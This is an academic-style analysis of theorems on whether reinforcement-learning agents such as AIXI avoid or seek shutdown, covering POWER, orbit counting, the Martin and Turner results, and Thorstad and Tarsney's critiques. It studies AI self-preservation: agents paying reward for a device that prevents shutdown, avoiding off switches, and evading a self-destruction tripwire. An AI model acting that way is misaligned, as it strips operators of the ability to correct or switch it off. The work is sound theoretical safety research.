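An agent that never jumps always sees the safe action followed by the usual percept. The deadly environment and a version in which the jump is harmless both predict this sequence perfectly, so their relative odds never change. (The harmless version has to be stipulated, because the scaling procedure would divide zero by zero after a certain death.) The agent's estimated chance of dying on its actual path is zero, while its estimate of what would happen if it jumped keeps its initial value. The agent therefore believes that it will live forever, but not that it is incapable of dying. It could come to believe that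 it is incapable of dying only by taking risks and surviving them.

Whether the agent jumps depends on its prior and on the rewards. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI never will. This is certain for AIμ, but it requires an assumption for an agent that has to learn. Suppose the agent considers the cliff equally likely to be deadly or harmless. Staying put yields a reward of 1 per step, and jumping yields r per step if the cliff is harmless. An agent that survives one jump knows that the cliff is harmless and can keep jumping, so the plan to jump has an average value of r/2 per step. If r is below 2, the agent never jumps and its odds stay even. If r is above 2, it jumps at once and is then either dead or certain that jumping is safe.

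A fear that the agent never tests can also be false. If r is 1.5 and the cliff is harmless, the agent forgoes a third of the available reward forever. A comment on the forum post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* describes a more extreme case, meant to make an agent repeat "I am stupid" for a very long time. Nearly all of the agent's prior weight goes to a "Hell" environment that returns the same inputs and rewards as a standard universal prior, so ordinary experience does not expose the mistake. The starting weights also depend on the universal machine used to measure program length, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* presents cases where an unlucky choice of machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Experience can correct the effects of such a choice along the path the agent takes, but not necessarily its beliefs about actions it avoids.

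### Precautions against shutdown

Suppose that shutdown ends the agent's percepts, and that at every step its operators have a 10% chance of switching it off, whatever it does. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step it survives, with successive rewards weighted 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Its expected total reward is about 4.7, compared with 10 if there were no risk of shutdown. An agent that knows about the risk would therefore give up as much as 5.3 units of reward for a device that permanently prevents shutdown.

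An agent that learns by the odds in the table would give up at most 5.3 times its current probability of danger to get the device. That limit is 2.6 if the device is first offered at the start, 1.4 after ten survived steps, and 0.6 after twenty. If the device requires giving up 1, the agent declines any first offer made after fourteen or more steps. It still prefers to survive, since its rewards are positive and death is worth zero, but it considers danger too unlikely to justify that sacrifice.

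The same belief makes the agent more reckless. In the perilous environment of Wyeth and Hutter, an agent that knows the odds always takes the safe action, which is worth 1. An agent that gives even odds to this environment and its normalised version takes the dangerous action, because it values that action at 4/3, the average of 2/3 and 2. Each time it survives, the odds it gives to the safe, normalised version double.

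Operators could not rely on this to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, because it works only on dangers that the agent has repeatedly faced and survived. If the agent believes that a particular action, such as walking up to an off switch, would end its percepts, it avoids that action as it avoids the cliff, and keeps its belief. This also creates a problem for the tripwire that Martin and colleagues propose, in which an agent with negative rewards destroys itself. If the method works only some of the time, each failed attempt is evidence that it does not work at all, and the agent may turn to something else.

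The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues cannot model this, because their agent has nothing to learn about its environment. If it has a 10% chance of entering the terminal state, it keeps using 10% in its calculations however long it has avoided that state. It may accept shutdown because its reward function makes the terminal state attractive or because avoiding it would lose too much reward, but never because it has wrongly concluded that shutdown will not happen.

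## The theorem that optimal policies tend to keep options open

Turner and colleagues base their argument on symmetry. If everything the agent could do after one action has a counterpart among the things it could do after another, then the action that leaves more possibilities open is optimal at least as often. They illustrate this with an environment of eight states, small enough to check by hand.

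### The options in a small environment

The agent begins at Start, where it can go left to L, go right to R, or enter the terminal state End. Every move always succeeds.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | L, R, End |
| L | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R | R1, R2 |
| R1 | R1, R2 |
| R2 | R1, R2 |
| End | End |

The two branches differ in one respect: the agent can stay in R2, but it must leave L2 immediately.

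The agent's options from a state are the visit distributions (lists of discounted visits) it can produce from there. End has only one, with 1/(1 − γ) visits to End. L1 has two, because the agent can stay there forever or alternate between L1 and L2. Alternating gives 1/(1 − γ²) visits to L1 and γ/(1 − γ²) visits to L2. R1 has three, because the agent can also move to R2 and stay there. Start has eleven, of which four go through L, six go through R, and one goes straight to End.

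Some options are never the only best choice. Alternating between R1 and R2 is one of them, since staying in whichever state has the higher reward is at least as good. Alternating between L1 and L2 can be the only best choice, because the agent has no better way to collect a high reward at L2. Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if some reward function makes it strictly better than all the others. Five of the eleven options from Start are non-dominated, two in each branch and the one that leads to End.

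### POWER

Turner and colleagues adopt the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s, so it measures how well the agent can pursue one particular goal from there. They average it over a distribution of reward functions and make two adjustments. They subtract the reward of s itself, since the agent has no control over already being there, and they rescale the result so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

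POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At End the agent receives the same reward R forever, so V* − R is γR/(1 − γ). The rescaling cancels the other factors and leaves R, which averages 1/2, so End has a POWER of 1/2. At R1 the agent can settle in R1 or R2, whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate.

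L1 lies between them, with a POWER of

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is about 0.61 at γ = 1/2 and falls towards 7/12 (about 0.58) as γ approaches 1. When L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step. The highest possible POWER is the average value of the largest reward in the environment, which is 8/9 for eight uniform draws. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay in any of them.

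An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, reflects how much the agent's actions can influence its observations a chosen number of steps later. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach by then. Turner and colleagues give a case where its value keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. POWER avoids this problem because it accounts for the whole discounted future.

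An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average. With uniform rewards, R has a POWER of 2/3 and L has the same POWER as L1. At any discount rate between 0 and 1, going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than entering End.

These rankings depend on the distribution of rewards. If End is certain to have a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0, then End has a POWER of 1 and R1 has a POWER of 0. So a claim that R1 generally gives the agent more power than End has to hold across many distributions, and Turner and colleagues need a way to count them.

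### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A permutation of the states changes which state gets which reward, but not the reward values or the moves available to the agent. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. If the eight states have eight different rewards, the orbit has 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight members, one for each state that could have the 1.

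Comparing two actions in an orbit means counting the reward functions for which the first action is optimal and the second is not, and then those for which the reverse holds. Turner and colleagues say that the first action is optimal for most reward functions if the first count is at least as large as the second in every orbit. The table compares going left with going right at γ = 0.9 in three orbits.

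| Rewards | Members of the orbit | Left optimal, right not | Right optimal, left not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at one state, 0 elsewhere | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 at two states, 0 elsewhere | 28 | 8 | 10 |
| −1 at two states, 0 elsewhere | 28 | 6 | 11 |

The tie in the first row satisfies the definition, so "most" can mean exactly half of the members that distinguish between the actions.

The definition also covers distributions over reward functions. A distribution's orbit contains every distribution that can be produced from it by permuting the states. A single reward function is a distribution that gives that function all the probability, so the theorems do not require any uncertainty about the agent's goal. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member and the inequality must hold for it. This is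 why R1 cannot have less POWER than End under uniform rewards.

### Why the larger set cannot lose the count

The central step of the proof matches every reward function that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set. In the small environment, the matching permutation swaps the rewards of L and R, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2, and leaves the rewards of Start and End unchanged.

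Each of the four plans on the left has a mirror image on the right. For example, alternating between L1 and L2 corresponds to alternating between R1 and R2. The right branch has two more plans with no counterpart on the left, both of which end with the agent staying in R2.

Take a reward function for which the best plan on the left is strictly better than the best plan on the right, and exchange the rewards. Every plan on the left now has the value that its mirror image had before. Those mirror images were only some of the plans on the right, so the left's new best value is no higher than the right's old one. Conversely, the old value of the best left plan now belongs to a plan on the right, so the right's new best value is at least as high as the left's old one. In short,

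new left ≤ old right < old left ≤ new right.

After the exchange, going right is strictly better than going left. The exchange doesn't change the value of End, so if the left branch was at least as good as End before, the right branch is at least as good as End now.

Repeating the exchange restores the original reward function, so the exchange never turns two different functions into the same one. Within an orbit, each function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so at least as many functions favour the right as the left.

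It can be larger because some functions that favour the right have partners that also favour the right. Suppose R2 has a reward of 1, L2 has 0.8 and every other state has 0. At γ = 0.9, the agent does best on the right, where it can stay in R2. After the exchange, R2 has 0.8 and L2 has 1. The agent still does best on the right because it can collect 0.8 on every step there, while on the left it can collect 1 only on every other step.

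The same matching works for POWER. Proposition 6.6 states that if the options at one state include a copy of the non-dominated options at another, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. The copy must come from a permutation that, like the exchange above, undoes itself when applied twice. R1 therefore has more POWER than L1 for most distributions, and L1 has more than End. Turner and colleagues caution that these are separate comparisons. The distributions that rank L1 above End may differ from those that rank R1 above L1, so most distributions need not put all three in that order.

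### The result for any discount rate

Proposition 6.9 applies this reasoning to actions. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, the proposition draws two conclusions for every γ from 0 to 1:

- The action with more options seeks more POWER for most distributions, provided that the agent cannot return to the current state after taking the other action.
- The action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, provided that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking one of these two actions now.

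Going right satisfies both conditions when compared with going left. Turner and colleagues give the more practical example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies should tend to avoid doing so.

The copy requirement is strict because the visit distributions must match step by step. If the right branch had an extra corridor between Start and R, the agent could still reach all the same places, but it would reach them one step later, with a different discount. No permutation could then turn the plans on the left into plans on the right, so the proposition would not apply.

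For the same reason, the theorem does not cover the choice between going right and entering End, even in the original environment. An agent that enters End spends every step after the first in a single state. An agent that goes right must pass through R, where it cannot stay, so none of its plans follows this pattern.

The conclusion can also fail in this case. In the earlier orbit, where two states have a reward of −1 and the others have 0, entering End is optimal and going right is not for seven of the 28 members. Six of these put one penalty at R and the other anywhere except End, and the seventh penalises both R1 and R2. Going right is optimal and entering End is not for only six members. These counts are the same at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Going right is optimal less often because the agent has to pass through R, and having two places to settle afterwards does not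 make up for this.

### The result for average reward

Turner and colleagues obtain conditions that are easier to satisfy by considering an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an infinite future. A single visit to R has no effect on that average. Only the fraction of time the agent eventually spends in each state matters, and they call the set of these fractions a recurrent state distribution. Six such distributions are possible from Start. The agent can end up spending all its time in L1, R1, R2 or End, or splitting its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2.

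Proposition 6.12 concerns POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1. If the recurrent state distributions available from one state include a copy of the non-dominated ones available from another, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. The time the agent takes to reach its long-run pattern of states doesn't affect this comparison.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, the larger of which contains a copy of the smaller. No other non-dominated distribution may involve a state that appears in either set. Under these conditions, average-optimal policies end up in the larger set for most reward functions. For seven members of the orbit with two penalties, going right is now average-optimal and entering End is not. The reverse holds only for the member that penalises both R1 and R2.

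Environments with a regular layout often contain the necessary copies. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can move reliably among three similar rooms. The agent could settle into the same patterns in each room, so the patterns divide into three matching sets. For any two of the rooms, an average-optimal agent therefore tends to end up in one of them rather than in the third.

Irregular randomness can break this match. Suppose one action lets the agent choose between two states in which to stay forever. A second action lets it aim for one of three other such states, but it reaches the chosen state with probability 0.4 and each of the other two with probability 0.3. If the five states have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first action gives the higher average reward in 84 of the 120 possible arrangements. The second action offers more destinations, but the agent has too little control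 over which one it reaches.

In other cases the theorem doesn't apply but its conclusion still holds. If an attempt to avoid shutdown fails one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in a state X forever, the expected average reward is 0.9 times the reward of X plus 0.1 times the reward of End. This exceeds the reward of End exactly when X has the higher reward, just as it would if the attempt always succeeded.

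An agent that cares almost equally about every future step is close to one that maximises average reward, but the results do not transfer completely. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER in the limit also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding question about optimality to future work. That question needs care because, in the orbit with two penalties, the count is seven to six in favour of End however close γ comes to 1, but seven to one against End in the average-reward case. The counts differ because End and a state on the right may both yield 0 forever. The two then tie on average reward, but a single penalty on the way decides between them for the discounted agent. If a reward function has a single best recurrent state distribution, the discounted agent and the average-reward agent agree on where to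 end up once γ is close enough to 1.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action that seeks more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

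A simple layout gives the same numbers. From the start, the agent can go to A or B. From A it can stay or move to B, and from B it can stay or move to C, which is terminal. An agent at A can settle in any of the three states, so the POWER of A is the average of the largest of three uniform draws, which is 3/4. An agent at B can settle only in B or C, so the POWER of B is 2/3.

If A has the highest reward, as it does for a third of reward functions, the agent should go there and stay. If B or C has the highest reward, the agent can reach it sooner by going directly to B, and passing through A would replace one step at the best state with a step at a worse one. Going to A keeps every option open, but an agent that already knows where it wants to end up has no use for the extra option. The relation between POWER and optimality therefore has to be proved for particular environments, because it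 doesn't follow from the definitions.

The difficulty disappears at a fork where the two actions lead to separate sets of recurrent state distributions and one set contains a copy of the other. Proposition 6.12 and Theorem 6.13 then both favour the action with the larger set. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common in environments with irreversible actions, and the choice between shutdown and continued operation is one such fork.

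### From the corollary to shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies Theorem 6.13 to a single 1-cycle, a state in which the agent can choose to stay. If the agent can be certain of reaching either of two different 1-cycles, then for each of the two, average-optimal policies end up elsewhere for most reward functions. If a third 1-cycle is available, the preference is strict in at least some orbits.

The corollary concerns only where the agent stays. The robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay there forever, but it may still cross that spot. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so it must never enter one if it is to end up anywhere else. From this, Turner and colleagues conclude that if a terminal state represents shutdown and the agent can reach other 1-cycles, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

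The argument applies only when the agent can avoid being shut down. In the earlier example, operators have a 10% chance of switching the agent off at every step, so it is certain to end up in the terminal state. Every policy therefore has the same average reward and is average-optimal. Turner and colleagues accordingly limit their warning about agents that would stop people from deactivating them to cases where this is physically possible.

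When an alternative exists, the average-reward agent will give up any finite amount of reward once to get it, because a finite loss makes no difference to an average over an infinite future. The discounted agent in the same example would give up at most 5.3 units of reward for a device that permanently prevents shutdown. An average-reward agent would give up a million units for the device if it could then earn slightly more per step than in the terminal state.

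### Pac-Man and the size of the majority

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man. They keep its rules of movement but replace its usual score with an arbitrary reward function. If the player goes left, a ghost will kill it, whereas the other directions lead to thousands of recurrent state distributions. The corollary implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

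The result concerns immediate death. The "game over" state records the final position, so dying later and elsewhere leads to a different terminal state. Those later deaths are among the alternatives that make it worthwhile to stay alive now. A player may avoid the nearby ghost to reach a game-over screen with a higher reward.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reduce the game to three final outcomes: being killed by the ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. The table lists every way to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

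| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases. The original theorem guarantees only half, because it matches each reward function that favours death with just one that favours staying alive. Here each has two such partners, since one can swap the reward for death with that of the cherry or the apple.

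Turner and colleagues had asked whether more such symmetries guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. Suppose the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, and the permutation that produces each copy leaves the other copies in place. Each reward function that favours the smaller set then has n partners that favour the larger, and no two functions share a partner. For example, suppose the smaller set is a single terminal state, and that state has the highest reward. Swapping its reward with the third alternative's gives the third alternative the highest reward, so we can tell from the result which rewards were swapped.

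If a members of an orbit strictly favour the smaller set, at least n × a members strictly favour the larger one. The smaller set's share of the members that distinguish between the two is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). Counting ties as agreement, the larger set is at least as good for at least

n/(n + 1)

of every orbit.

In the environment with eight states, End is one of four 1-cycles, so avoiding it is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. When all the rewards are different, End can be the best place to finish only if its reward is higher than those of L1, R1 and R2, which is true of exactly a quarter of the permutations (10,080 out of 40,320). For Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that dying immediately may be average-optimal for as few as one in a million reward functions.

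The bound also applies when several terminal states represent shutdown, and n then depends on the ratio of other 1-cycles to shutdown states. If there are ten shutdown states and 990 other 1-cycles, n is 99 and at least 99% of each orbit favours staying on. But if a robot can idle in any of a thousand positions, and the model has a separate shutdown state for each, n is 1 and the guarantee drops to one half. The guaranteed majority therefore depends on how finely the model divides up the ways of being shut down and the ways of continuing.

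In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) draws a stronger conclusion from these theorems, that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", although the count behind the theorems is not a probability.

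## The reward of the dead state and whether the results agree

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent whose rewards are all negative takes the first certain death available to it. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it average-optimal to stay out of a terminal state. The two results are compatible because they treat the reward of the dead state differently. Martin and colleagues set the value of death at zero whatever the other rewards are, while Turner and colleagues permute the dead state's reward along with those of the other states.

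### Ten places to settle

A small example shows how much this difference matters. The calculation appears in neither paper, though it uses only their definitions.

An environment has one dead state, which the agent can never leave, and n living states. From any living state the agent can stay, move to any other living state in one step, or enter the dead state. An agent that maximises average reward therefore settles in whichever of the n + 1 states has the highest reward. A discounted agent does the same here, because every state is one step away.

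Suppose that all n + 1 rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so death is best with probability

1/(n + 1).

It makes no difference whether the rewards are positive or negative.

Now fix the reward of death at zero and draw each living reward independently and uniformly from the interval between −c and 1 − c. The number c is the share of this interval that lies below zero. Each living reward is negative with probability c, and death is best only if all n of them are negative. The probability of that is

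cⁿ.

The table gives the results for nine living states.

| Reward of death | Living rewards | Probability that death is best |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the others | Any continuous distribution | 0.1 |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 to 1 (c = 0) | 0 |
| Fixed at 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 (c = 0.5) | about 0.002 |
| Fixed at 0 | −0.9 to 0.1 (c = 0.9) | about 0.39 |
| Fixed at 0 | −1 to 0 (c = 1) | 1 |

The case c = 0 corresponds to Theorem 7, on agents that avoid death, and c = 1 corresponds to Theorem 8, on agents that seek it. When c is between 0 and 1, the probability that death is best depends on the number of living states. At c = 0.9, a single living state has a 10% chance of being better than death, but the best of nine has a 61% chance. With 99 living states, the probability that death is best falls to about 3 in 100,000. Having more options therefore favours survival even when the reward of death is fixed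 at zero, except at c = 1, where no living reward can be positive and extra living states make no difference.

The self-destruction tripwire that Martin and colleagues suggest requires the best living reward the agent can find to stay below zero, so it isn't enough for living rewards to be low on average.

The two ways of assigning rewards give the same probability when c is about 0.77. They also agree on average. If c is itself equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the overall probability that death is best is

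integral over c from 0 to 1 of cⁿ = 1/(n + 1).

Adding c to all the rewards changes no choice. It makes the living rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and gives death a reward of c. If c is uniform on the same interval, all n + 1 rewards are independent draws from one distribution. The figure of one in ten therefore suits an observer who knows how wide the range of rewards is but has no idea where death falls within it.

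POWER, the measure of a state's usefulness for many goals, also depends on c. In this environment, the POWER of a living state is the average value of the highest of the ten rewards. With the dead state's reward fixed at zero, this is 0.9 at c = 0, about 0.40 at c = 0.5, about 0.03 at c = 0.9, and 0 at c = 1. The dead state's POWER is 0 for every c. A living state never has less POWER than the dead one, because a living agent can still choose to die. At c = 1 the two are equal, so the agent loses no POWER by dying.

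### Theorem 8 and the minority of an orbit

Suppose the nine living states have rewards of −0.1, −0.2 and so on down to −0.9, and the dead state has a reward of 0. Then Theorem 8 applies, and the agent enters the dead state at once.

These ten rewards can be arranged among the ten states in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. The zero falls on the dead state in one tenth of them (362,880). In the rest it falls on a living state, and the agent does best to settle there. Corollary 6.14, the result of Turner and colleagues about single 1-cycles, guarantees that at least half of the orbit favours ending up somewhere other than the dead state, and here nine tenths of it does. The corollary allows for the remaining tenth, in which the dead state has the highest reward. Theorem 8 states a condition that puts an agent in that tenth.

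The rest of the orbit can also be translated into the terms of Martin and colleagues by subtracting the dead state's reward from all ten rewards, which returns death to zero without changing any choice. If a permutation gives the dead state −0.3, then after the subtraction death is worth 0, three living states have rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other six have rewards from −0.1 to −0.6. So each permutation is equivalent to an agent for which death is worth zero but a different number of living states are better than death.

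| Dead state's reward before subtraction | Living rewards after subtraction | Share of the orbit | Best place to settle | Theorem that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All negative | 1/10 | Dead state | Theorem 8 |
| −0.1 to −0.8 | Some positive, some negative | 8/10 | A living state | Neither |
| −0.9 | All positive | 1/10 | A living state | Theorem 7 |

The results agree wherever both apply. Theorems 7 and 8 cover the two ends of the orbit, where all living rewards have the same sign. The count also covers the large middle, where the signs are mixed and one good living state is enough to make survival optimal.

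### A distribution that fixes death at zero

The power-seeking theorems apply to every distribution over reward functions, including one in which death is certain to be worth zero. But they do not predict shutdown avoidance for the agents of Martin and colleagues, because the theorems' conclusion is only guaranteed for most permutations of a distribution, and most permutations of this one move the zero to another state.

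The distribution with death fixed at zero and c = 0.95 has an orbit of ten members, one for each state that could have the guaranteed zero. In the original member, the dead state has it, and death is best with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. In each of the other nine members, a living state has the guaranteed zero and the dead state's reward is random. Death is then best only if the highest of the nine random rewards is positive (probability about 0.37) and belongs to the dead state (probability 1/9), so the probability that death is best is about 0.04.

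In nine of the ten members, survival is more likely to be optimal than death, so the theorem holds by a wide margin. The exception is the only member in which the reward of death is fixed at zero, so the other nine are irrelevant to someone who knows that death is worth zero.

This problem does not arise when all the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, because the orbit then has only one member. Otherwise, it may be impossible to infer anything about the original distribution from what holds for most of its orbit.

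### Permuting rewards in a universal agent

A universal agent's percepts include its rewards, so swapping the rewards of two situations defines a new environment in which the same observations come with different rewards.

For AIμ, this produces a different agent, because AIμ is defined by the environment it knows. AIXI remains the same agent with the same prior, but it now faces a different world and must learn the new rewards from experience.

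Swapping a living reward with the reward of death takes an extra step, because a semimeasure contains no death reward. One first has to convert the environment into its equivalent with a death percept, and then change that percept's reward from zero to, say, −0.3. The new environment is valid, but it no longer matches a world in which the percepts stop. Adding 0.3 to every reward restores the match.

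AIXI's prior also does not weight all permutations equally. Specifying one arrangement of ten rewards takes up to about 22 bits, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's starting weight. Apart from a fixed overhead, a shuffled environment can therefore start with a weight millions of times smaller than the original's. Environments whose rewards follow a simple pattern get more weight than most of their shuffled versions. These weights represent AIXI's expectations about the world, not the likelihood that designers will choose a particular goal. Still, equal weighting is a choice, and a prior meant to be universal does not use it.

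### Adding a constant to some rewards or to all

Adding the same number k to every reward, including that of the dead state, doesn't change any of the agent's choices. It also raises the POWER of every state by k, so every comparison across the orbit stays the same.

Adding k only to the living rewards can reverse the agent's choice. In the example with rewards from −0.1 to −0.9, adding 0.05 doesn't change the choice because the best living state is still worse than death. If k exceeds 0.1, that state is better than death and the agent chooses to live. At k = 1, the living rewards run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent meets the conditions of Theorem 7.

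One tenth of the permutations of 0 and the nine negative rewards favour death, as do one tenth of the permutations of 0 and the nine positive rewards. The addition moves this particular agent from the minority of the first orbit to the majority of the second. The reward range that Martin and colleagues treat as a self-preservation parameter therefore has no effect on the proportions in the orbit.

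The effect on the random version of the example is just as large. Adding k to the living rewards lowers c by k. Starting from c = 1, adding 0.1 cuts the probability that death is best from 1 to about 0.39, and adding 0.5 cuts it to about 0.002.

### What a count says about designers

Turner and colleagues qualify their equal weighting of reward functions in a footnote and in their discussion section, because designers do not choose a reward function by shuffling numbers. Without prior information, they write, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the conditions of their theorems hold. But people do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems provide no evidence for this last claim, which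 is about the difficulty of design.

A simple calculation shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose that designers are w times as likely to choose any given reward function that favours death as any given one that favours life. With n living states and no tied rewards, the probability that death is best rises from 1/(n + 1) to

w/(w + n).

With nine living states, w = 9 is enough for even odds. With a million living states, w has to be a million, but a designer can achieve this with one instruction that sets the dead state's reward above the maximum for all the others. When the majority is large, someone choosing at random is unlikely to hit the minority, but the minority can still be easy to choose on purpose.

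*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) develops this into a general criticism, which Thorstad calls designer neutrality. The criticism is that the theorems describe what might happen if nobody exercised any judgment, whereas we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices people will make. Thorstad mainly targets the use of the theorems in arguments about AI catastrophe, but the criticism applies equally to shutdown.

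Thorstad considers two ways to interpret a claim about most permutations. On the internal reading, the claim is about how a particular agent will behave. But that agent maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs about its reward, so what it would do under permuted beliefs is irrelevant. On the external reading, the claim is that the designers or the training environment could easily have differed in a way that gave the agent a permuted reward. This would make the count of permutations relevant, but it is a substantive claim about design that needs its own argument.

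Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a numerical example in the eight-state environment. End has a reward of 3, L1 and L2 have 2, R1 and R2 have 1, and the remaining states have 0. With these rewards, the agent shuts itself down. Swapping End's reward with that of a state on the right makes the agent go right instead, and a similar swap makes it go left. Thorstad calls such permutations motivationally inert, because an agent acts on the values it has. The most natural way to make them significant is to say that the agent was lucky to end up with values that favour shutdown.

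How lucky can be worked out for average reward. The eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements, and End is the only best place to finish in 321 of them, or about 19%. If every arrangement had been equally likely, this would have been roughly a one-in-five outcome. The theorems do not establish that the arrangements were equally likely, so they do not establish that the agent was lucky. (Thorstad credits the theorems with ranking both rooms above shutdown at every discount rate. The orbit with two penalties is a counterexample, and the general guarantee is limited to average reward.)

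### Dreamland and the old lady

Another of Thorstad's examples relies on how the theorems count states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Its states might represent harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems favour entering it over either room.

If m connected dream states replace the dead state in the environment with nine living states, and all the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, the best state is in Dreamland with probability m/(m + 9). This probability is one half for nine dream states and 0.9 for 81.

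Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. The fact that shutdown is only one state is then no reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

The fixed-zero model corresponds to the second answer. If every dream state is worth zero, Dreamland is best with probability c⁹ however many states it contains, so dividing death into more states cannot make this kind of agent choose it. The agent may still avoid death, depending on whether any living reward is positive.

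Thorstad's 2024 paper also offers an analogy in which a person can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If helping has the highest moral value, 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange the four values give that value to one of the other actions. This does not show that a person with even moderate moral understanding and motivation is likely to harm her. The analogy works because we already know something about such people, so it leaves open what to expect of an agent whose values we do not know.

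### Symmetry as ignorance

Tarsney (2025) addresses that case in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He agrees with Thorstad that earlier theorems did not provide a satisfactory general account of power as a convergent goal. He replaces MDPs with decision trees, whose branches end in a finite set of outcomes, and assumes that agents maximise expected utility.

Tarsney defines a "random agent" by how its utility function is drawn. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes must be exactly as likely as any permutation of it. No region of possible utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent must be almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Tarsney intends these conditions to express an observer's ignorance about the agent's final goals, so they do not require designers to choose goals at random.

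If each of the ten states in the example counts as an outcome, a random agent chooses death with probability exactly one tenth. This does not require independence, because the symmetry makes every outcome equally likely to be chosen as long as the agent breaks ties at random. This answers the internal reading, since the permutations represent the observer's uncertainty and have no role in the agent's reasoning.

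Tarsney claims only a default tendency, meaning what to expect of an agent before learning anything about its goals. This supports a worry about real systems only if developers would find it hard to be confident, before deployment, that training had removed the tendency. He says it is currently unclear whether this will be hard. He and Thorstad therefore agree that the symmetry argument cannot establish a risk without a premise about design, but they disagree about how useful the argument is without one.

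Tarsney's reply is convincing for an observer who knows nothing about the agent. But designers usually know which event counts as death and what reward, if any, follows it. Under the symmetry condition, death is as likely as any other outcome to have the highest utility, and a designer who has fixed death's reward at zero has reason to reject that assumption.

This knowledge does not necessarily make the agent more willing to shut down. Martin and colleagues describe rewards between 0 and 1 as the standard choice. If designers use that range and give no reward after the end, c is 0 and death is never best in the example, whereas the count gave it a one in ten chance of being best. Designers also have a practical reason to avoid the agent of Theorem 8, which would quit at the first opportunity and do no work. Thorstad's criticism shows that the count is weak evidence that agents will resist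 shutdown, but the criticism is not evidence that they will accept it.

### Is the zero a convention?

The fixed reward of zero for death deserves the same scrutiny as the equal weights. The choice of zero is a convention, because death's reward affects the agent's behaviour only through its rank among the rewards available while alive.

For Martin and colleagues, this ranking follows from the rule that steps which never happen add nothing to value. They note that adding an explicit death state to the model and setting its reward can override it. AIXI as usually defined has no such state, so its definition gives death a value of zero. The same is true of any program that adds up rewards until the agent stops and maximises the expected total. By choosing a range for the other rewards, the designer of such a program also decides how death ranks against survival, perhaps without having thought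 about the value of death.

None of this shows that every agent must treat death as worth zero, and Tarsney's discussion of survival suggests a different value. A destroyed agent can have no further effect on the world, so it faces a single lottery, meaning one fixed set of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney supposes, with some idealisation, that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, which would make death worth exactly as much as inactivity.

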